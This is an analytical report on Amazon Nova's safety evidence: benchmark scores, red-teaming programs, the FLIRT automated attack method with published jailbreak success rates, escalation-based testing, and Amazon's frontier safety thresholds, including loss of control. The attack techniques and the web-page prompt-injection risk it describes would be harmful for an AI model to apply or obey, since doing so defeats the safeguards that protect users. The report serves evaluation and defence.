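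Nova 2 Lite had the best score in the comparison on the Aegis benchmark, with 85.84 out of 100. Nova 2 Pro led on WildGuard with 84.88, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 84.71. On Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, the best Nova model scored 57.79 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58.86. Amazon describes "significant jumps" over the first generation, which is true of most of the results, but Nova 2 Pro scored 81.39 on Aegis, below the original Nova Pro's 84.37.

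These scores are useful to a customer who wants to use Nova to moderate a forum. They are weak evidence about Nova's own behavior, since a model can recognize a request for a bomb recipe and answer it anyway. Amazon concedes that the test is "not directly related to model safety".

### Test results in the service cards

AWS's service cards for Nova 2 Lite and Nova Act, both dated 2 December 2025, partly address the complaint by including results for safety and fairness.

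| Product | Test prompts | Number of prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Attempts to get harmful answers, for example on self-harm or animal abuse | 6,400 | Over 98% safe responses |
| Nova 2 Lite | Toxic prompts, including gore, insults, hate symbols and sexual content | 8,500 | Over 95% safe responses |
| Nova 2 Lite | Attempts to get biased answers | 1,400 | 95.8% safe responses |
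| Nova Act | Requests for unsafe activities, such as fraud or help with weapons | Not given | 96.4% blocked |
| Nova Act | Requests to spread stereotypes or inflammatory comments | Not given | 99.5% blocked |

The results look better as percentages than as counts. Nova 2 Lite may have responded unsafely to as many as 127 prompts in the first test and 424 in the second, and it did so for about 59 in the third. Nova Act failed to block about one in 28 harmful requests.

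Chance has little to do with these figures. In the first technical report, Amazon gives a formula for the margin of error on a benchmark score S from N questions, at 95% confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / N)

For the bias test, with S at 0.958 and N at 1,400, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. The prompts are a much larger source of uncertainty, because all five datasets belong to Amazon and nobody outside the company can tell whether they are hard. Almost any recent model would score high on a set of blunt requests.

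AWS tested Nova 2 Lite's harmlessness on "several proprietary datasets" but chose to publish the harmful-prompt result for only one of them. The other results may be similar or worse. AWS also doesn't break down the published figures by language or severity, so the failures in the first test could be tasteless jokes or usable instructions for hurting someone.

The scores also measure the model and its filters together. AWS attributes the toxicity result to Nova 2 Lite's "end-to-end guardrails". A combined score is the right measure for a customer on standard settings, but the card has no figure for the model without its filters.

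The most useful missing number is how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on every test in the table and be useless. AWS also tested Nova 2 Lite on harmless prompts and lists the non-toxic WildChat set among its benchmarks, so it presumably knows this rate. Publishing it beside the safety scores would show how much usefulness the model loses to achieve them.

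The published results for Nova Act do not cover its most worrying danger, prompt injection. The agent reads web pages and acts on them, so an attacker can plant instructions in a page. AWS trained Nova Act to deflect these attacks but says it cannot guarantee success every time. It sensibly recommends that customers limit the agent to approved websites, give it only the tools a task needs and restrict its access to local files. But AWS does not say how often the attacks succeed, so customers will struggle to decide whether to let the agent use a payment page.

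Scores aren't a standard feature of the cards either. AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, a card dated five weeks earlier, describes tests for bias and stereotyping without giving a result. AWS writes that a search for "engineer" or "nurse" will return a more balanced mix of men and women "than before", but doesn't say how balanced the results were then or are now. For robustness, the card names several public benchmarks, again without scores.

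### Evidence for each dimension

The next table covers the three technical reports and the service cards for Nova 2 Lite, Nova Act and Nova Multimodal Embeddings. "Description" means Amazon describes a test without giving its result. "Nothing" means Amazon describes its measures but no test of whether they work.

| Dimension | Main measures | Evidence published | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
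| Fairness | Safety training; filters | 95.8% safe responses (Nova 2 Lite); 99.5% blocked (Nova Act) | Number |
| Explainability | Research on model behavior; advice to customers | No test of whether explanations are accurate | Nothing |
| Privacy and security | Removal of some personal data; access controls; encryption | Internal privacy benchmarks and red teaming, without results | Description |
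| Safety | Safety training; separate reward model; filters | Over 98% and over 95% safe responses (Nova 2 Lite); 96.4% blocked (Nova Act) | Number |
| Controllability | Training data; filters; work with METR | Adversarial prompts written by experts, without results | Description |
| Veracity and robustness | Varied training data; web search and document retrieval | Factual-accuracy scores among the capability results; robustness method without a score | Number for veracity, description for robustness |
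| Governance | Responsible-AI review from the design stage; specialist assessments | No audit or record of outcomes | Nothing |
| Transparency | Service cards and reports; watermarks | An outside grade for one document | Number, from outsiders |

Amazon publishes more evidence for veracity than appears in its responsible-AI chapters. The performance section of the Premier report gives the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as 86.3% when it could search the web. In Amazon's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.1% and GPT-4.5 scored 89.1%. The Nova 2 Lite card, which a buyer is more likely to read, says only that Nova models "perform well" on general knowledge.

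For robustness, AWS describes a demanding test in the same card. Testers make small changes to each prompt that leave its meaning alone, and the model gets credit for a prompt only if it answers every version correctly:

robustness = prompts answered correctly in every version / all prompts

If each prompt has five versions and a model answers each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, its robustness score would be 0.95^5, or about 77%. The score shows when a model's success depends on how a prompt happens to be worded. Unfortunately, AWS withholds it, possibly because a respectable model could look poor on it.

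Explainability has the weakest support of the dimensions that customers can test for themselves. AWS suggests that customers who want to understand an answer ask Nova 2 Lite to reason step by step. Yet when they turn on extended thinking, the service replaces the reasoning with "[REDACTED]" but still charges for the hidden text. AWS does warn customers about this limitation if they need to audit the model's reasoning. Even visible reasoning would be imperfect evidence, since the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

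Governance is harder to express as a number, but Amazon could still report how many launches its reviewers delayed, or how often they sent a model back for more training. The service cards for Nova 2 Lite and Nova Act describe the review process in nearly identical words, although one product writes text and the other operates a web browser.

The AI Accountability Lab, an outside research group in Dublin, graded the public summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires AWS to publish for Nova 2 Lite. It gave the summary a C+ for both transparency (71.93%) and usefulness (62.3%). The summary mostly followed the official template's structure, but it did not list the large public datasets individually, and its descriptions of the data were too general. The grades cover one document about one model, so they don't measure the transparency dimension as a whole.

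The documents can also be hard to find. *Nova Canvas*, AWS's short Bedrock page on the image generator, refers readers to the service card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, which generate text, for information on Canvas's development and performance. AWS had published a separate card for Canvas in December 2024.

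## Red teaming by staff, outside firms and automated tools

Amazon red-teamed the first Nova models using its own staff, outside specialists it hired, and a program that writes attacks automatically. The December 2024 technical report devotes about two pages to this work, more than either of the later Nova reports does. Those pages give many counts of people, prompts and techniques, but almost no information about how often the attacks worked.

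### Amazon's own red team

Amazon's testers take requests that Nova refuses when made openly and try them again with the purpose disguised. They may change a prompt's wording, structure or medium, for example by using an image. According to Amazon's post *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, published the day after the launch announcement, the team compiles known attack techniques, expands the list with the help of Amazon's own models, divides the techniques into finer types and then runs automated tests.

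This work produced more than 300 techniques, which Amazon sorts into seven categories. The testers used them singly and in combination, across several languages and types of input. They can't have tried more than a small share of the possibilities, since 300 techniques make 44,850 pairs even before counting languages and input types. The choice of what to try therefore matters more than the number of techniques. Amazon describes that choice only in outline, saying that the team assessed each alteration for its effectiveness, its likelihood of success and its novelty to that version of the model. Amazon must therefore have at least rough success rates for individual techniques.

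Besides testing for harmful text, the team looked for ways to extract sensitive data, trigger unauthorized actions or make the service less available to other users. Images were another concern because Nova can both describe a scene and read the words in it, and the words may contradict the scene. Amazon added guardrails for such cases.

After each round, the testers reported patterns of failure, which guided the next stage of development. Amazon also added examples from red teaming to its private benchmarks, so that a later version would fail a test if an old fault came back. This is sensible, but Amazon gives no example of a pattern the testers found or a change that followed. A single case, with the failure rate before and after the fix, would have been more informative than the number of techniques.

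### The outside specialists

Amazon had promised the White House that it would have outsiders test its models. It names four testers for the first Nova models and says it chose them partly because they had done similar work for other AI developers.

| Tester | Subject | Design | Result in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence | Hate speech, political misinformation, extremism and other topics | Over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories | None |
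| Deloitte | Biology | 30 questions, with follow-up on worrying answers | None stated |
| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry | Automated tests on sets of 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals; two exercises done by hand | "Consistent accuracy" on one test, without a score |
| Nemesys Insights | Radiological and nuclear material | Eight experts, two teams, two scenarios, a six-hour planning cycle | None |

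ActiveFence, a content-moderation company with over 150 subject experts, wrote an average of about 485 prompts per category. Some tried to elicit harmful content, while others tried to manipulate the model's behavior or extract information. Readers of the report cannot tell whether Nova's failure rate on these prompts was closer to 1% (about 97 bad answers) or 20% (about 1,940).

Deloitte's team, formerly a firm called Gryphon Scientific, specializes in biology and AI. It asked Nova 30 questions about knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon, then judged whether the answers were accurate and useful for that purpose. According to Amazon, the team probed further where the model had first replied with "potentially concerning information". The red-teaming pages contain nothing closer to an admission of failure than this phrase, which suggests that at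 least one answer worried the experts. Amazon does not report how many answers raised concern or what the follow-up found.

Thirty questions are also too few to rule out much. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 30 questions drawn at random from a larger set. Its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Deloitte presumably chose its questions for their importance rather than at random, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it shows why the experts' judgment of the answers matters more here than a pass rate.

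The Gomes Group ran its largest test on the 362 common chemicals. It asked Nova for each one's NFPA diamond, the colored label that warns firefighters about health, fire and reactivity hazards. The test used 1,810 prompts, five per chemical, in single questions and longer conversations. Accuracy was consistent between the two formats, but Amazon doesn't give the figure, so readers can't tell how often Nova was right. High accuracy is desirable here, since a warehouse worker may need this information. The set of 39 hazardous chemicals, which includes controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents, is more relevant to misuse. The group ran three automated evaluations on that set, but Amazon doesn't report their results.

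Nemesys assembled eight people with operational and technical knowledge to work through two scenarios about non-state groups acquiring dangerous material. They drew up and refined threat plans, and Nemesys then tested the model's responses directly and ran uplift studies. Amazon does not explain how the two teams differed or whether Nova improved anyone's plan. With so few participants, the experts' written opinion would be more informative than an average score, and Amazon could have summarized it in a sentence without revealing details of the plans.

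### What ActiveFence published

ActiveFence, now called Alice, has published its own accounts of the work. In *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, Berger (2025) claims that the company shortened red teaming "from weeks to mere hours". Later in the post, Berger says that a process that used to take six to eight weeks now takes hours or days. Faster results help a developer that is still training a model, but Berger works for the vendor and gives no data from the Nova project.

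ActiveFence later tested Nova Premier by hand, in what it calls a blind evaluation, and compared it with rival models. Its case study, *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment*, reports that Nova was safer than its competitors, but does not name them or give a score for any model.

Alice (2026) has since reissued the case study under the company's new name, making stronger claims but still giving no numbers. The new version adds that the findings directly informed Amazon's decisions before launch. It also attributes a sentence to Rahul Gupta, Amazon's responsible-AI lead, that the earlier version used in its own description of the project's impact, with only the company's name changed. Gupta may well have approved the wording, but the quotation is better read as marketing than as Amazon's independent assessment of the tests.

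### How the automated tool works

Human red teaming is expensive and slow, so Amazon also uses a program to write attacks. It adapted the program from Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming (FLIRT), a method that Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) developed at Amazon before Nova existed. "In-context" means that the attacking model learns from examples in its prompt, without retraining. The method needs only the target model's answers, not access to its weights.

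As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and the shop wants to know whether customers can get the chatbot to reveal it.

1. People write a few seed prompts, which are questions that might lead the chatbot to reveal the ending.
2. A separate language model, the "red" model, reads these examples and writes a new question of the same kind.
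3. The chatbot answers the new question.
4. A classifier estimates the probability that the answer reveals the ending.
5. The program uses that score to decide whether the new question should replace one of the examples.
6. The red model reads the updated examples and writes another question, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the red model has four examples with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and it writes a new question that scores 0.9. The program replaces the weakest example with the new question, which raises the total from 2.0 to 2.7. If the new question had scored 0.1, the program would have discarded it. Over many rounds, the examples get better at drawing out the ending, and so do the questions the red model writes by imitating them.

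This selection rule has an obvious weakness: once the red model finds a question that works, it tends to repeat it. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore let the program pursue several goals at once. It keeps the set of examples X with the highest weighted total:

Score(X) = λ₁ × O₁(X) + λ₂ × O₂(X) + …

Each O measures one goal, such as success or variety, and each λ is that goal's weight. When the researchers gave variety more weight, the prompts became more varied but succeeded less often.

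They also tried simpler rules. One replaces the oldest example with each new success, so the human seeds soon disappear and the attacks may drift from their original purpose. Another replaces only the most recent addition and leaves the other seeds alone. A combined rule, Scoring-LIFO, also replaces only the most recent addition, but normally only when the new prompt improves the score.

### What the FLIRT experiments found

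Mehrabi and colleagues mainly attacked Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, including versions with added safety features. They ran each rule for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of seeds and counted how often classifiers flagged the resulting image as unsafe. They compared the results with a 2022 method that generates a large batch of prompts and picks examples from it but doesn't update those examples during the run. They also ran a smaller experiment on GPT-Neo, an early text model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, followed in parentheses by the percentage that were unique.

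| Target | Scoring alone | Scoring-LIFO | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 85.2 (57.1) | 69.7 (97.3) | 33.6 (97.8) |
| Stable Diffusion, medium safety | 90.8 (30.8) | 56.3 (95.1) | 23.9 (98.7) |
| Stable Diffusion, maximum safety | 41.0 (88.8) | 34.6 (96.8) | 14.1 (98.0) |
| GPT-Neo (text) | 50.9 (84.8) | 52.4 (95.3) | 9.9 (100.0) |

The highest success rates overstate how well the method works because they count repeated prompts. Against the medium-safety version, scoring alone succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only about 308 of its 1,000 prompts were distinct. The 2022 method succeeded with about 239 prompts, nearly all of them distinct. Scoring alone therefore had about four times as many successes, but at most about a third more distinct successful prompts. Scoring-LIFO is the more convincing result, since it roughly doubled the older method's success with almost the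 same variety.

In another experiment, Mehrabi and colleagues rewarded the red model for writing prompts that a toxicity filter would score as inoffensive. With this reward, the share of toxic prompts used against Stable Diffusion fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, but 53.6% of the prompts still produced unsafe images, down from 93.2%. An input filter that checks only the tone of a request would miss many of the prompts that produce unsafe images, which is a good reason for Amazon to check Nova's answers too.

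The attacks also carried over between models. Of the prompts that worked on ordinary Stable Diffusion, 54.7% also worked on the version with maximum safety. A developer can therefore learn something about a new model by replaying attacks that worked on an old one.

The main weakness of the experiments is that the same classifiers guided the search and measured its success. If a classifier wrongly labels a certain kind of picture unsafe, the red model may learn to produce that kind of picture, and the results will count as successes. Mehrabi and colleagues tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping up to 20% of the classifier's labels, and scoring alone still succeeded 77.6% of the time. But random errors largely cancel out over many rounds, whereas a search can exploit a systematic one. The targets were also weak by the time Nova appeared. GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion parameters and no safety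 training, so its failures are little evidence of how Nova would do.

For Nova, Amazon starts the FLIRT loop with prompts that human evaluators have flagged, grouped by responsible-AI dimension. It uses the prompts that succeed as examples for the next round. Amazon has extended the program to longer conversations, other languages and images, and also uses it to look for harmless requests that Nova wrongly refuses. It does not publish the number of rounds or the share of attacks that succeeded against Nova. The only FLIRT success rates it has published are for other developers' models.

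### Changes for Nova Premier and Nova 2

Amazon kept the same three-part approach for Nova Premier in April 2025 and described it in one paragraph. It added Innodata, a data company, to the outside testers. It also reported "enhancing" FLIRT for multilingual and multimodal attacks, although it had already claimed both in its December 2024 report. The later version may cover more languages or kinds of image, but Amazon doesn't say what improved.

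The specialists' work changed more clearly. The Gomes Group tested whether using different names for the same chemical exposed a weakness. Nemesys moved from testing how material could be acquired to testing threats against nuclear facilities, including insiders, cyberattacks and physical assault. Amazon described Deloitte's task in almost the same terms as before. This time it left out the numbers of questions, chemicals and experts it had given for the first models, so readers no longer had even that measure of effort.

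In the Nova 2 report of December 2025, Amazon extends the automated tests to agents, which act through other software, and to the new speech and image features of Sonic and Omni. This was necessary because an agent can do harm without writing anything offensive. The report says Amazon uses outside red teaming "as needed", depending on the subject and the expertise required. Amazon again names ActiveFence and Innodata, but it no longer names the weapons specialists in its account of red teaming. Five more companies (Chatterbox Labs, PrismAI, EnkryptAI, Grayswan and Aymara) assessed the guardrails, but the report doesn't include any of their results.

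Amazon published findings from outside tests of Nova Premier by ActiveFence and PRISM Eval in a separate post, *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*. PRISM Eval's Behavior Elicitation Tool adapts its attacks as it probes a model's guardrails. Amazon commissioned both evaluations once the final model was ready, so they are more relevant to customers than tests of an early version, but they can't show what earlier red teaming found or whether Amazon fixed it. Amazon also chose which evaluations to write up and put its favorable conclusion in the post's title.

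### Testing Nova 2 before it was finished

The Chatterbox study is the only public account of how well attacks on Nova worked during training. Amazon installed Chatterbox's software, AIMI, inside its own network so that it could test unfinished models without sending them outside the company. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a conference poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, adds detail to their earlier, unfinished paper on the same work. Amazon and Chatterbox staff met "bi-weekly" to discuss the results, and even the Amazon members of the testing team did not see the test prompts.

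AIMI starts from a fixed set of prompts, which allows a comparison between models. It then modifies a prompt step by step until the model gives a harmful answer or the software runs out of changes, a method Chatterbox calls progressive escalation. It can also combine techniques, which exposed weaknesses that single techniques had missed. Red Hat, the software company that Chatterbox is now part of, puts escalation first among the lessons of the study. Red Hat has a commercial interest in saying so, but the finding is plausible because real attackers don't give up after one refusal.

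Dupuy and colleagues measure attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. Nova's coding ability rose during training, but its safety improved less steadily. An intermediate version had a slightly lower attack success rate than a later one that was better at coding. The researchers explain that more safety data does not always make a model harder to attack, because some of it teaches the model to stop refusing harmless requests.

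The two latest versions had similar overall rates but were vulnerable to different techniques, a data point the paper did not include. A company should not approve a new version just because its average is as good as the last one's, since an attacker needs only one technique that works.

The poster charts attack success for several versions, but its text gives just one number: the researchers kept the automated judge, which decides whether an answer is harmful, above 95% accuracy. That sounds high, but it may not be enough to compare versions that both resist most attacks. Suppose only 2 in 100 attacks truly succeed, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless answers. The measured rate would be:

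(0.02 × 0.95) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.068

The judge would report 6.8%, and most of the "successes" would be grading errors. The researchers also changed the judge during the project because it handled some kinds of answers from new versions of Nova badly. They don't say whether they re-graded the older versions. If they didn't, part of the slight difference between two versions could come from the change in judge.

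Dupuy and colleagues report that Nova also improved on separate internal tests, and they sensibly avoid attributing all of the improvement to Chatterbox. They had no comparison model trained without the feedback, so the study cannot show how much the arrangement helped. It supports the more modest conclusion that frequent testing revealed setbacks during training that a single test at the end would have missed.

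### The bug bounty and the university tournament

Amazon has also opened Nova to people who are neither its employees nor its contractors. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* describes a program in which outside researchers look for faults in Amazon's AI tools, with access to Nova due to begin the year after the announcement. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon answered yes to a question about incentives for disclosing vulnerabilities, but the question also covers metrics and reporting channels, so the answer does not specifically confirm that Amazon offers incentives.

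Contractors are paid to run tests, while bounty hunters are normally paid for finding faults, which gives them a different motive. But Amazon's bounty program admits only researchers and academic teams that the company selects, which may exclude the people most inclined to embarrass it. Selection is easier to defend for tests related to weapons than for ordinary jailbreaks, which anyone with an AWS account can attempt anyway.

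*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a university tournament in which five teams built automated attackers and the other five built AI coding assistants meant to resist them. The attackers held multi-turn conversations with the assistants, and Amazon gave the teams annotated data between rounds so that both sides could improve. This is closer to real conditions than a fixed benchmark, because each side has to respond to what the other has learned.

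The students developed new methods for attack and defense, including ways to make a model reason about safety before it answers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that the finals were over and quoted Eric Docktor, an Amazon security chief, who valued the chance to see security ideas "hold up under real adversarial pressure". Amazon later announced another university program, on secure and trustworthy AI agents, according to the University of Washington's *Engaging the AI community through building, research, and shared learning*.

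Amazon built a special coding model as a baseline for the challenge, and the teams attacked assistants that other students had made. Despite the challenge's name, they did not test the Nova models on sale, so the results aren't evidence of how safe Nova is. A customer who sees the challenge listed among Amazon's safety efforts should regard it as research funding, though the teams' methods may have improved later Nova models.

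### Why Amazon may withhold the results

The three technical reports show that Amazon put real effort into red teaming and used people with relevant knowledge. They do not report how often attacks succeeded, which failures were serious or what Amazon fixed. The reports do not explain these omissions, but several reasons are plausible.

Security is the most respectable reason for withholding red-teaming results. Nobody should publish Deloitte's questions or the plans that Nemesys's experts drew up, and a detailed list of successful jailbreaks would also help attackers. But a failure rate for a broad category such as hate speech would help them very little. Amazon's researchers published success rates for attacks on Stable Diffusion, along with their code and seed prompts. Alice reported in November 2026 that half of the outputs from 14 image generators were unsafe in a test with 1,510 adversarial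 prompts. Both companies evidently consider some failure rates safe to publish.

A better argument is that the rates are easy to misread. They depend on how hard the testers try. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. A company that lets its testers keep trying can therefore report a higher success rate for attacks than one that stops them after the first refusal, even if its model is safer. Amazon could publish the number of attempts beside the rate to make this clear. It could also publish results from the same test for an early version and the released one, which would show whether the fixes worked.

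Commercial caution probably explains more of Amazon's decision not to publish these results than either argument does. A headline about a 10% failure rate would hurt sales, and few readers would ask how difficult the test was. Amazon's publishing choices are consistent with this explanation. It wrote a separate post about two outside evaluations that reflected well on Nova Premier, but left out the results of most others. Those other tests did not necessarily go badly, since a company may also withhold a result that is mediocre or hard to explain.

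Large customers may be able to learn more than the public. Alice describes its work on Nova Premier as "audit-ready evidence", which suggests that there are records someone outside Amazon could examine. A bank or hospital choosing a model could reasonably ask AWS for these records and for the failure rates in the categories that matter to its use.

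## Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon's red teamers test for harms ranging from insults to nuclear smuggling. The Frontier Model Safety Framework covers only the most serious of these. In it, Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose capabilities cross a threshold without appropriate safeguards. The document is eight pages long, and the last three mostly describe security that Amazon already applies across the company.

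### How the policy came about

In July 2023, Amazon joined other AI companies at the White House in making looser, voluntary commitments. Amazon's *Our commitment to the responsible use of AI* lists them, including red teaming for biological and cyber risks and protection for unreleased model weights. They did not specify what a company should do if its red team found something alarming. That October, Amazon wrote a safety policy for the AI summit in Britain. *AI Safety Summit*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes it as an account of Amazon's existing work on testing, security and documentation.

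At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the companies went further and agreed to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. Amazon published its Framework in February 2025, around the time of the Paris meeting. Krishna and colleagues say the commitments were made in Paris, but Amazon traces them to Seoul in the Framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies have published such a framework, while six others that agreed to, including Mistral AI, have not.

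In the Framework, Amazon thanks METR for feedback during drafting but does not say what METR recommended or whether Amazon accepted the advice. METR later contributed to the tests of Nova Premier, so it helped assess a model against a policy it had commented on. That is probably an advantage, since METR knew what the policy was for, but METR's involvement does not imply approval. METR warns that listing a company's policy on its website does not mean it endorses the policy's substance.

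### The three thresholds

Amazon sets one critical capability threshold in each of three areas. The last column of the table gives examples of models that could be dangerous but would not meet the threshold.

| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it could | A model that might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Give a non-expert interactive, expert-level instruction that materially helps them to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon | One that helps a trained chemist but that a novice could not follow |
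| Offensive cyber operations | Materially help a moderately skilled attacker to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks that use them | One that automates attacks on flaws that are already known |
| Automated AI research and development | Take over from human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks | One that does most of the research but needs people for the rest |

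For weapons and cyberattacks, the help must go beyond what people can get from public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon calls this extra help "material uplift" but does not define "material".

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Although Amazon never gives a number for its threshold, they count its reference to uplift as a relative strength because it shows some awareness that a threshold should ideally be a number.

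Amazon compares its model with existing tools but does not say whether those include other companies' models. If they do, the uplift from Amazon's model shrinks as rival chatbots improve, and Amazon could release an increasingly dangerous model without changing its policy. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies measuring risk relative to their competitors, a practice that could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

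The Framework's threshold for AI research requires full automation, so it offers little warning. A model that could do nine-tenths of the work of building its successor would already change how fast Amazon develops models, but it would fall below the threshold. The Framework also restricts only public deployment, while a model that could replace AI researchers might pose the greatest danger inside Amazon, before any customer had access to it.

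### From the first test to the launch decision

The Framework applies to frontier models that Amazon develops, so it does not cover Claude or other third-party models that Amazon sells on Bedrock. It does not define "frontier" by size, cost or computing power, so readers could disagree about whether it covers a small model.

Amazon promises to run tests during training, before deployment, and before any major update to a deployed model that could meaningfully increase its abilities. It does not promise to test on a fixed schedule. If someone writes better software for running an unchanged model as an agent, the model may become more dangerous without triggering a new test. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 0% both for how often it promises to test and for how it accounts for improvements made after training.

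The tests come in two stages. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" tests whether the protections are adequate. Testing capability first makes sense because a refusal can hide an ability. To measure a model's knowledge of explosives, testers usually need a version without filters, and preferably one that does not refuse. Amazon does not commit to using such a version, or to any particular amount of time and computing power. It lists automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies as its methods, and accepts that a single test will rarely be enough. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 25%, and OpenAI 90%, for showing that their testers would try as hard as a real attacker.

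If a result exceeds a threshold, the evaluators must report it to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. They do not have to report results just below a threshold to those executives, although the people who review the launch see all the results. The senior vice president is also responsible for shipping the product. For Ergo, that executive was presumably Peter DeSantis.

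Amazon's "senior leadership", a term the company doesn't define, then approves the safeguards and makes the final decision. The Framework gives no role to the company's board. The evaluators therefore report results but have no formal power to stop a release, which is up to executives.

### A hypothetical model that crosses the cyber threshold

Suppose Amazon trains a coding model that does well on automated tests of finding software flaws. Amazon then runs an uplift study with 40 people who have an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Twenty may use only the internet, and the other twenty also get the model without its filters. Nine people with the model find a new flaw and build a working attack, compared with two people without it. The uplift is the difference in success rates, 45% − 10%, or 35 percentage points.

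With groups this small, the margin of error at 95% confidence is wide:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 20) ≈ 0.25

The true uplift could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 points. Someone has to decide whether that is "material", and two honest evaluators could disagree, especially if they suspect that the true figure is near the bottom of the range. If Amazon decides that the model has crossed the threshold, the Framework requires roughly these steps:

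1. The evaluators report the result to the three executives.
2. The development team plans safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for attacks, filtering its output and protecting its weights more tightly.
3. Senior leadership reviews the plan, including how Amazon will measure whether the safeguards work, and approves them.
4. Amazon tests the model again with the safeguards in place.
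5. Senior leadership reviews the new results and decides whether to launch.
6. Amazon publishes information about the evaluation in connection with the launch.

Suppose three of twenty people succeed with the protected model. The uplift has fallen to five points, but the margin of error is still about 20 points, so the true uplift could still be as high as 25. Amazon would learn more by asking experts to attack the safeguards repeatedly, because malicious actors will try more than once, and the Framework's example of adequate protection is preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors."

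If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon must delay the model's release until it has better ones. It does not have to stop training the model or start work on a different one. The Framework also does not provide for withdrawing a model already on sale if a later test shows that it has the same capability.

The rules work less well for a model with open weights, such as Ergo. Amazon's examples of safeguards include filters and a process for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks, and both depend on Amazon running the model. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The remaining safeguards are removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to resist later tampering, and neither is dependable against a skilled user who has the weights. The Framework has no separate rule for open-weight models, but crossing a threshold ought to mean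 that Amazon doesn't release the weights.

### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

According to the announcement reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, Amazon worked with specialized firms to test Ergo under the Framework in four areas. Two were existing areas, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The two new areas were loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, and harmful manipulation, where a system changes people's beliefs or behavior in ways that harm them. The February 2025 text of the Framework contains no threshold for either new area.

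Amazon appears to have added the additional areas during 2026. Its Hiroshima answers of late 2025 still listed the original three and linked to the original file. Its tests of Nova 2 Lite, published in January 2026, covered the same three. Amazon had promised to revisit the Framework at least once a year, so a review was due by February 2026. It may have revised the Framework then or later, or it may have tested Ergo in more areas than the Framework required. The Ergo announcement does not cite a revised version, and the February 2025 text appears to be the only one Amazon has published.

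Automated AI research is missing from the announcement's list. Amazon introduced the list with "including", so it may have tested that area too. Amazon may also have counted automated AI research as part of loss of control, as Stelling and colleagues do.

New law probably prompted the change, and the European Union's AI Act is the more likely cause. Amazon signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires signatories to assess the same four areas that Amazon named for Ergo. METR's (2025) example policy for developers also uses those four areas and adopts the EU's term "systemic risks". Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office under the Code. Amazon could therefore have given regulators a revised text that the public hasn't seen.

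California's SB 53 is a weaker explanation. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and update it every year, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The law counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but not manipulation.

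SB 53 may not apply to Ergo at all. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whereas the EU presumes a systemic risk above 10^25. A common rule of thumb for a model's training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 55 billion active parameters, Ergo would reach the Californian limit at about 300 trillion training tokens and the European one at about 30 trillion. Amazon has not published how many tokens it used. Other developers of large open-weight models have reported tens of trillions, so Ergo could plausibly exceed the European limit but probably not the Californian one. This estimate is rough because it omits later stages of training, which also count toward both limits. Amazon might still fall under SB 53 because of another model.

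If SB 53 applies to Amazon, its Framework carries more legal weight than a voluntary policy. The law covers models that a company uses only internally, which Amazon's launch rules do not restrict. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because a policy full of undefined terms is hard to violate, the fines give companies some reason to keep their wording vague.

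Amazon's policy on the two new areas is hard to assess without published thresholds, because outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped Ergo's release. Harmful manipulation is particularly difficult to define, since advertising and political campaigning also change people's minds. Amazon may publish the thresholds it used in the Framework report that it called "upcoming" at Ergo's launch.

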